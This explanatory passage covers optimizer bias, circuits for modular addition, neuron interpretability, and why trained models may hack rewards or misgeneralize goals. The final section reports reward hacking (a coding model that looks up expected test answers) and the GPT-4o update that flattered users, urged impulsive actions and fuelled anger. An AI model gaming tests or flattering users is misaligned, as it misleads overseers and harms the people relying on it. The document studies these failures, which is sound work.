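where yₙ is the right answer, +1 or −1. This is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary between the two classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

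The starting point stops affecting the direction of the weights because the weights grow forever. If the earlier input (1, 2) is the only example and its class is +1, a run from (3, 0) reaches (3, 0) + t × (1, 2), where t grows without limit, so the direction approaches (1, 2) regardless of the 3. With several examples, the exponential tail of the loss determines the direction. An example with w · x = 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with w · x = 10, so the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient.

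Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why further training can improve a classifier that already gets every training example right. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard theory links larger margins to better performance on new examples.

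In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses whose tails shrink too slowly. The result also depends on the optimizer, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam has a different bias. In the two-weight example, the gradients for w₂ are always twice those for w₁, but Adam's separate step sizes cancel the difference, so both weights move by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), Adam moves towards (1.67, 1.67), a fourth perfect fit, which outputs 1.67 for the input (1, 0).

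### Strong patterns before weak ones

Networks with more than one layer also show simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions before, or instead of, more complex ones. The clearest mathematical case is a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It can compute only what a single linear layer could, but it learns differently because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layers' weights.

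The relationship between inputs and outputs in a dataset breaks down into separate patterns, each with its own strength. (Mathematically, these are the singular vectors and singular values of a correlation matrix.) Let s be a pattern's strength in the data and σ the strength that a two-layer network has learned so far. If the weights start very small and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, gradient descent with tiny steps follows

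dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The network's value for a pattern, σ, grows slowly while it is small, then rapidly, and stops growing when it reaches the pattern's strength, s. This takes time roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, and the network starts at 0.001 for both. When the strong pattern has reached 99% of its final value, the weak one has reached about 2%. The loss falls in stages, with a plateau before the network learns each new pattern.

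Muon removes these stages. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses Spectral GD, a simplified version of Muon that makes the update exactly equal in strength in every direction and keeps no running average. Under Spectral GD, every pattern grows as t² until it reaches its own limit. In the example, both patterns have a strength of 1 at time 1, when the weak one is complete and the strong one is a quarter done. The strong one finishes at time 2. Spectral GD is faster because it avoids the plateaus, but training no longer passes through a phase in which the network contains only the strongest pattern.

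In this linear model, both methods eventually learn the same function, so the order matters only if training stops early. A nonlinear network can fit its data in more than one way, and what it learns first can affect what else it learns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, but networks used only the simplest. Scrambling all the other features left the networks' performance perfect, while scrambling the simplest reduced it to chance.

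Part of the bias towards simple functions comes from the network's architecture rather than the optimizer, because simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites an earlier study that estimated which functions would be most common if a network's weights were drawn at random and only the networks that fit the training data were kept. SGD tended to find largely the same functions.

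### A digit and a tell-tale pixel

To test whether these differences carry over to nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel added to each image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so all the 3s had it in one place and all the 4s in another. The classifier could therefore identify every digit from either its shape or the pixel's position. The researchers trained it with SGD and with Muon on identical data, after choosing the best learning rate for each.

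They then tested the classifiers on images in which the two cues disagreed, such as a 4 with the pixel assigned to 3s. Early in training, the SGD classifier relied almost entirely on the digit, while the Muon classifier learned both cues together, which is consistent with the linear theory. By the end of training, the SGD classifier still classified images by the digit more often than by the pixel, while the Muon classifier used the pixel more often. Training ten times as long did not change which cue dominated under SGD.

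Each network had learned both cues. A simple linear classifier fitted to its last hidden layer could recover the digit and the pixel perfectly. The optimizer changed how much each cue counted towards the network's answer.

SGD first learns the pattern that is strongest in the data, so a simplicity bias does not always favour the pixel. Checking one spot is a simpler rule than recognising a handwritten 4, but a digit covers many pixels. With a faint extra pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images containing only the digit, but Muon did better when the researchers made the pixel brighter. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images carried the pixel. These comparisons use the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Finding that point requires test images without the shortcut, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have.

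### Shared structure or memorised pairs

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a network with seven input sources and seven outputs, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 by its own set of vectors. Every output should give the same target vector for the same number. All the information passes through one shared layer, so the efficient solution is to translate every source into a common code. But the training data pair each source with only two outputs, covering 14 of the 49 combinations, and the shared layer is large enough to memorise those 14 separately.

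The network trained with SGD and the one trained with Spectral GD both fitted the training data, but only the SGD network gave the right outputs for the 35 combinations left out of training. Its shared layer effectively used four dimensions, one for each number, while the Spectral GD network's shared layer used many more.

An earlier analysis of this task explains the difference. Under ordinary gradient descent, each combination that a component serves adds to its gradient, so a component that serves many combinations grows much faster than one that serves only one. Spectral GD removes this advantage by equalising the sizes of the updates. The solution then depends on other things, such as the random starting weights.

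A third experiment trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Counting by threes gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The training sequences included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 but not −2. After training with SGD, the model predicted steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2. It did poorly after training with Muon, and it also failed with Adam and AdamW.

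SGD's advantage in this experiment disappeared when the researchers introduced any of three features that real language models have. This happened when they replaced the squared error with the loss that language models use, when they added layer normalisation (a standard rescaling of the values inside a network), and when they added the fully connected layers that transformers normally contain.

Recent theory also suggests that no optimizer is better in general. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a linear classifier whose inputs are matrices and whose training labels are partly wrong. Each input contains a signal shared by all examples of its class, plus an individual quirk, like a single altered pixel, that lets the classifier memorise that example. In a simulation with 100 training examples, the researchers changed only how the quirks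 were arranged. When all the quirks lay along a common direction, like altered pixels in a single column, Spectral GD classified new examples almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the quirks were scattered, gradient descent did much better. Both methods fitted every training label after one step, so an engineer could not have used the training loss or accuracy to tell which arrangement the data had.

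### Adam's richer features

A year earlier, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) had compared SGD with Adam in *The Rich and the Simple* and reached a more favourable view of the newer optimizers. In their main example, the two classes form clusters of points that a bent boundary separates best. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one of the two useful inputs, while a simplified Adam learns a bent one that uses both. The benefit on ordinary test data was small, about 0.3 percentage points in one experiment with the full Adam.

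Adam's advantage over SGD was much larger when a shortcut that worked in training failed at test time. The researchers trained a two-layer network to distinguish images of the digit 0, which had a small red patch in the corner, from images of 1s and 2s, which had a green one. They then swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with Adam classified 86% of these correctly, against 66.6% for SGD. The SGD network also gave the same answer as a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for Adam, which suggests that it had learned a simpler function.

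In a harder task, each image had a 0 or a 1 in its top half and a car or a truck in its bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy on the group of test images where each network did worst.

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| After retraining only the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

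Both networks relied mostly on the digit, but they had also learned a good deal about the vehicles, and the Adam network had learned more. Adam also did better on the worst-off group in four established benchmarks, including one where the background of a photograph usually indicates whether a bird is a land bird or a waterbird.

The brightness test probably explains why these results seem to contradict the pixel experiment, in which Adam too could do worse than SGD. A coloured patch or a clean digit is a strong pattern, and a bias towards learning the strongest pattern first is harmful when that pattern is the shortcut. The same bias protects against a shortcut as weak as a single faint pixel. Vasudeva and colleagues say that richer features are not always desirable. To choose the better optimizer on these grounds, an engineer would have to know which patterns in the data are shortcuts and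 how strong they are.

### Choosing an optimizer for its bias

Pascanu and colleagues think that engineers should exploit these differences. They argue that an architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the optimizer helps determine which of those functions training can reach. They want researchers, who have mostly judged optimizers by speed, to design optimizers that produce solutions with particular properties, even if those optimizers are slower.

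Their main example is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned from an old one. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimizer that estimates how a change in one weight alters the gradients of others. Accounting for these interactions should let it avoid much of gradient descent's overshooting. Small networks learned three versions of a digit task in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. The team tuned each optimizer separately, gave all three the same starting weights and ran the experiment with ten seeds. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three. Its networks also represented the images in fewer dimensions, which may leave more room for later tasks.

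In a second experiment, a network was trained on 0s and 1s, then on 2s and 3s, and so on. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it lost much of its accuracy on earlier pairs but kept some. Reducing Adam's learning rate did not eliminate the difference.

Another of their examples resembles the run with squared weights. An existing method, Powerpropagation, writes each weight as a power of another number, so that weights near zero hardly move and engineers can later delete many of them with little loss of accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an optimizer can have the same effect on an ordinary network by multiplying each weight's step by a power of the weight's size. In the two-weight model, multiplying each weight's step by the weight itself takes gradient descent from near zero towards (0, 2.5) without writing the weights as squares.

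Given this equivalence, one might object that engineers could build the same bias into the architecture instead. Pascanu and colleagues accept this but reply that some biases are easier to express in an optimizer, and that someone who fine-tunes an existing model can change its optimizer but not its architecture. They also consider the objection that a network should learn from data without hand-made biases, and answer that every training procedure already has biases, so it is better to choose them knowingly.

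They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to finished methods, and the properties involved are broad, such as having few large weights or forgetting less. An optimizer that favours sparse solutions does not necessarily favour the digit over the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues made a more targeted attempt in the counting task. To imitate the stages of SGD, they let AdamW update only part of the transformer at first, then gradually let it update the rest. The model handled the missing step of −2 better than with ordinary AdamW, but the outcome varied greatly with the learning rate.

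### What is known for language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. Dragutinović and colleagues ran each of their experiments in minutes on a single graphics processor, and they note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD. In practice, developers of language models choose between Adam-like optimizers and Muon, and according to the paper's analysis, both lack SGD's simplicity bias.

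The choice of optimizer leaves consistent traces in language models. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, with Muon and with AdamW. Muon reached a slightly lower loss, 2.974 against 3.010 for AdamW. The Muon model's weight matrices also spread their effect more evenly over different directions. Stable rank, which measures this evenness, averaged 115 with Muon and 66 with AdamW. Each input strongly activated fewer units in the AdamW model than in the Muon model.

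When these models were fine-tuned on mathematics, instructions or code, the optimizer used in pretraining always gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old text. AdamW also gave the best trade-off for Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained with AdamW. Using Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning brought no clear benefit on mathematics, and a test on artificial text suggested that Muon encourages memorising examples at the expense of learning patterns. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also found that, in two small models pretrained with AdamW, switching to Muon-based methods for fine-tuning caused 1.6 and 2.1 times as much forgetting as staying with AdamW, at the same loss on the new data.

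A larger study found that this forgetting had little effect on final ability. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and varied the share of Muon steps from none to all, separately in pretraining and fine-tuning. They tested all 49 combinations with three seeds each. Matching the share of Muon steps across the two stages reduced forgetting, but did not noticeably raise the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Using more Muon steps in fine-tuning generally raised the score, whatever the pretraining optimizer.

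Their longer pretraining runs complicate that conclusion. The table shows average benchmark scores after pretraining on about 24 billion and 193 billion tokens.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

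In the longer runs, fine-tuning with Muon added 2.9 points to the model pretrained with Muon and nothing to the one pretrained with AdamW. This looks like a benefit from using the same optimizer for both stages, since scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between fine-tuning seeds. There was also no sign that Muon harms mathematical performance at this size, because the model trained with Muon throughout scored highest on both mathematics benchmarks.

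For existing models pretrained with AdamW, the choice of fine-tuning optimizer made little difference at the largest size tested. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, averaged 78.3 after fine-tuning with AdamW and 78.4 with Muon. The two optimizers also gave similar results when Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models of up to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

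These language-model studies measure loss, forgetting and benchmark scores. None of them has a test like the mismatched digit images, in which two cues that always agreed during training point to different answers. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't show whether models trained with AdamW and Muon rely on the same cues.

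## Do networks trained on the same task work the same way inside?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained networks arrive at their answers. They look for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. One of the field's central ideas is the universality hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the claim that networks that learn related tasks converge on similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or starting weights. If the hypothesis holds, findings about one network carry over to others; otherwise, researchers may have to analyze each new model from scratch.

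Much of the detailed evidence comes from networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and should output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. There are only n² possible inputs, so researchers can check a network on all of them.

### Adding on a circle

In a common version of the task, the network receives each number as a list of n entries, all zero except for a single 1. This format doesn't indicate that 3 is closer to 4 than to 20. The engineers supply the right answers and a standard classification loss. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract n if the sum were n or more, but gradient descent typically finds a method based on trigonometry.

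The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where the frequency f is how many times the numbers 0 to n − 1 wind round the circle. With f = 1 the numbers are in order, as on a clock face, and with f = 5 consecutive numbers are five places apart.

Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b, and passing a full turn takes care of the remainder. A layer's weights alone cannot do this, because the coordinates of the new point involve products of the old coordinates. The nonlinear function makes up for that. Let x and y be the two angles, and suppose that a unit, or neuron, computes cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ), where φ is a fixed offset called the phase. If the nonlinear function is squaring, the neuron's output is

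[cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ)]² = [1 + cos(x − y)] × [1 + cos(x + y + 2φ)]

and the second factor contains the sum x + y.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use squaring in most of the theory in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, but they found the same pattern in networks with the usual function, which turns negative totals into zero. They trained networks of 512 neurons with n = 23. The weights into each neuron followed a cosine curve of a single frequency. The weights out of it followed a cosine curve of the same frequency with twice the phase, as the 2φ in the formula suggests. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases were spread evenly round the circle, so the terms that depend on φ cancel when the network adds up the neurons' outputs. This leaves a score for each candidate answer c, proportional to cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is the right answer.

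With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. The table shows this for n = 31 with frequencies 1, 5 and 12.

| Candidate answer | f = 1 | f = 5 | f = 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Off by 1 | 0.98 | 0.53 | −0.76 | 0.75 |
| Off by 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 1.80 |
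| Off by 13 | −0.87 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

With f = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.98. With all three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.80.

A network's random starting weights determine which neuron handles which frequency. Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency, and He and colleagues prove that the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned in phase grows exponentially faster than the rest. A different random seed would assign the frequencies differently but lead to the same kind of solution.

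### Grokking

Networks often reach this method only after a long delay. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a network could fit its training examples perfectly, fail on almost all other examples for a long time, and then abruptly improve on them. They called this grokking.

In a typical example from *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 60% of the 961 questions possible with n = 31. By epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it answered every training question correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining questions did not pass 95% until epoch 1,220 to 1,450, depending on the seed.

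The leading explanation is weight decay, the slight shrinking of all weights at each step. In He and colleagues' account, the network first memorises the training examples, then weight decay gradually removes whatever isn't needed to fit them, leaving the periodic solution. Sager and colleagues measured the weight in directions that have no effect on the training outputs. It shrank to between 5.3 and 8.5 on average in the training methods that grokked, but stayed between 26 and 135 in methods that never got beyond memorising, such as one that uses only the sign of each slope. Among runs with the same method, though, this quantity did not predict which would grok.

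### Clock or Pizza?

Nanda and colleagues described the trigonometric method in 2023, in small transformers that used three to eight frequencies. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use a different method, which they called the Pizza. They called Nanda's method the Clock.

Clocks and Pizzas differ in what the network has computed by the end of its attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. A Clock has already computed the point at angle x + y, while a Pizza has only added the two original points to get (cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y), and later layers do the rest. This sum is easy to compute, but its length is 2|cos((x − y)/2)|, so points on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. For such pairs, the network has to use its other frequencies.

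Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two apart. Their measure, "distance irrelevance", compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b to how much it varies over all pairs. A value near 1 means the difference hardly matters, as in a Clock. According to Sager and colleagues, the original paper reported 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza, with the dividing line at 0.6. The Clocks came from transformers with ordinary trainable attention, while the Pizzas came from transformers whose attention was fixed and uniform. Some networks contained both. The existence of two methods looked like a counterexample to universality on one of the simplest tasks available.

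McCracken and colleagues replied that the two algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each first-layer neuron is active only for answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and combining the frequencies leaves only one.

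This account makes a prediction about numbers of frequencies. If m frequencies are drawn at random, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

An even chance of a 10% margin takes four frequencies when n = 59 and seven when n = 3,481, which is 59 squared. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and plain networks on a wide range of n, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. The exception was plain networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input layer, which used every available frequency, as He and colleagues' networks did. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can implement the same abstract algorithm.

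In December 2025 much the same team went further and argued, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that Clocks do not arise in practice. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's combined activity traces out over all pairs of inputs. They proved what this shape is in two cases, neither of which produces a Clock. If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, the shape is a flat disc, which is the Pizza's sum of two points. If the phases are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the two points separate.

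They then downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a frequency group, as expected for a disc. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of transformer also had nearly the same distribution of phases. The exception was a plain network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first. It formed a torus, but the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all of these as one family.

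Their appendix shows that the transformers still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures, moderately on distance irrelevance and by a large amount on a second measure, which tests whether the output responds the same way to changes in either input. A few neurons in the transformers with trainable attention also respond directly to the sum of the angles, as neurons in a Clock would.

Sager and colleagues' results do not settle the question either. All of their networks that grokked had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, and adding Pizza terms to a formula for the outputs barely improved its fit, so they conclude that none of these networks is a Pizza. But their networks receive the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high distance irrelevance in networks of that type, which they interpret as a torus.

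Both camps agree that the networks use circles, a few frequencies and a sum of scores. They disagree about the intermediate steps, and about how much those steps must differ before two networks count as using different algorithms. Even the description they share is incomplete. In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, the best-fitting trigonometric formula gives the right answer to every unseen question but accounts for only 57% of the variation in the output scores.

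### The same algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

Sager and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many neurons take part in the computation, and whether the training method determines this. They measured a neuron's importance by the size a of its outgoing weights, and defined

effective number of neurons = (sum of all a)² / (sum of all a²)

Four neurons count as two if their sizes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and as 1.6 if their sizes are 3, 1, 0 and 0. By this measure, ordinary training with Adam used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and about 84 were almost idle.

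The researchers then rescaled the gradients at each step so that every neuron in the layer received a learning signal, or credit, of the same size. They kept the direction of each neuron's gradient the same, along with the data, starting weights, loss and optimizer. The effective number rose to 254. A more direct test, which removes each neuron in turn and records the change in the right answer's score, showed a smaller rise, from 42% to 80% of the layer. The trigonometric method passed the same checks as before.

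| | Ordinary credit | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in effective use, of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on unseen questions | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons that can go, least important first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication afterwards | 1,800 | 1,940 |

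The spread-out circuit withstands damage better, while the concentrated one is easier to shrink. The concentrated network also learns subtraction, which uses the same circles, more than twice as fast as the spread-out one. Starting from the spread-out circuit is no faster than training a new network, which takes 1,410 epochs. About two thirds of the difference between the two trained networks comes from the concentrated network's idle neurons, which are free to take on the new task. When Sager and colleagues removed these neurons first, the concentrated network took 1,204 epochs. Both trained networks learn multiplication, which does not use these circles, more slowly than a new network, which needs 1,200 epochs.

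The cause is the size of a neuron's gradient relative to its weight decay. Decay pulls the neuron's weights towards zero, and a small gradient is too weak to offset it. Reducing the decay for such neurons, without changing the gradients, spread the circuit just as widely, but equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay the same did not have this effect.

Circuit size depended mostly on the training method and varied little between seeds, unlike the choice between recency and rarity in Liao and Liang's models. A compact circuit in a trained network may therefore be a product of the optimizer settings, not something the task requires.

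The effect is much weaker under the training methods used for language models. Sager and colleagues' main experiments mix weight decay into the gradient before Adam processes it, whereas AdamW applies the decay separately. With AdamW, the circuit already used 91% of the layer, and equal credit raised this only to 96%. In a language model with 30 million parameters, mixing decay into the gradient left 24% of neurons nearly unused, compared with 0.9% under AdamW.

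### Arithmetic inside a language model

Circles also turn up in large language models, which learn arithmetic while predicting text. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), some layers estimate the rough size of the answer while others compute its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine the last digit exactly. If the answer is 108, those remainders are 0 and 3, so the last digit must be 8.

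*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in its 18th layer, 0.2% of the neurons there. The model uses the same neurons to calculate what hour, month or weekday comes a given number of steps later, except that the few with the longest periods aren't used for months and weekdays. Llama reuses its base-10 addition for these questions, whereas a small network trained only on weekdays would presumably learn circles with seven positions.

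There is some evidence that separately trained models develop similar internal parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in the instruction-following version of the same Llama model that track the ones digit or the tens digit of a sum. Researchers had already found features of both kinds in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader form of convergence, which they called the "platonic representation hypothesis". They argued that models represent the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if one model learned from images and another from text. Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models agree more closely on the next word fits this idea, but it concerns only outputs. Similar representations also do not imply similar circuits. On a common scale of representational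 similarity from 0 to 1, Sager and colleagues' concentrated and spread-out networks scored 0.69 with each other, higher than the 0.57 for two ordinary networks with different seeds.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes the circuit that Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". About 1% of the neurons in each middle and late layer are enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and these neurons respond to a variety of numerical features. This doesn't necessarily contradict the work on circles, because a neuron that tracks the last digit of a sum could be one heuristic among many or one component of an algorithm, depending on how well the neurons work together.

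The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think such mixtures are typical of language models. On their reading of the evidence, models run many mechanisms in parallel, some more reliable than others, and several different combinations of them may be enough for the same task. Finding a sound circuit for a task therefore does not show that the circuit produced a given answer, since a cruder mechanism may have outweighed it. A wrong answer also does not prove that the model lacks a sound circuit.

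### How readable are single neurons?

The neurons in these arithmetic circuits have roles that people can describe. For years most researchers thought this was unusual. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and the standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts, and studied those models instead of the neurons.

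In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated responses were extensions of one another. During training, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

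In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

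Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. But individual facts were spread over many neurons, so changing just a few rarely made the model get a fact wrong.

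It is less clear that larger models are easier to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone explaining a single prediction would therefore have many more neurons to account for, even if every one had a clear label.

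None of these percentages measures how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain. A list of what each neuron does leaves out how thousands of neurons combine to produce a particular answer, and the well-understood combinations, such as those for two-digit addition, cover a tiny part of what a frontier model can do. For a long time, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to decompose such models fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the past year the team had moved towards work expected to benefit safety sooner, such as tracing the causes of particular unwanted behaviours and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.

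## Why can a model earn high reward and still learn the wrong goal?

Training adjusts a model according to a score, and there are two reasons the result may not be what engineers want. The score may not measure what they intended, so the model can score well by doing something else. Even if the score does measure it, the model may score well in training for a reason that no longer holds afterwards.

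A flawed objective can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes a fixed set of tests. The model can earn the full reward by writing a program that looks up the expected answers in a list, even though that program is useless for any other input.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even with a perfect objective. The model keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with a blue door and some other red object, the agent may go to the red object instead. "Goal" here means only what the agent's behaviour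 consistently brings about, whatever goes on inside it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model that hacks its reward still scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the original reward once circumstances change. Measuring the reward in new mazes would therefore expose the red-seeking agent, but rerunning the same tests would not expose the cheating program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can have both faults.

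### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage such sycophancy, but the problem came from the reward used in training.

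OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward combines many signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

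A small change in how much user approval counts toward the reward can change which reply training favors. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and quality the rest, the honest reply earns 0.82 and the flattering one 0.75. If approval makes up 40%, the honest reply earns 0.74 and the flattering one 0.80, so training makes flattery more probable.

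OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the launch, but none of the ones used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

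The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the longer one, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may well be a better measure, but users can also stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

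### Why rewards miss their target

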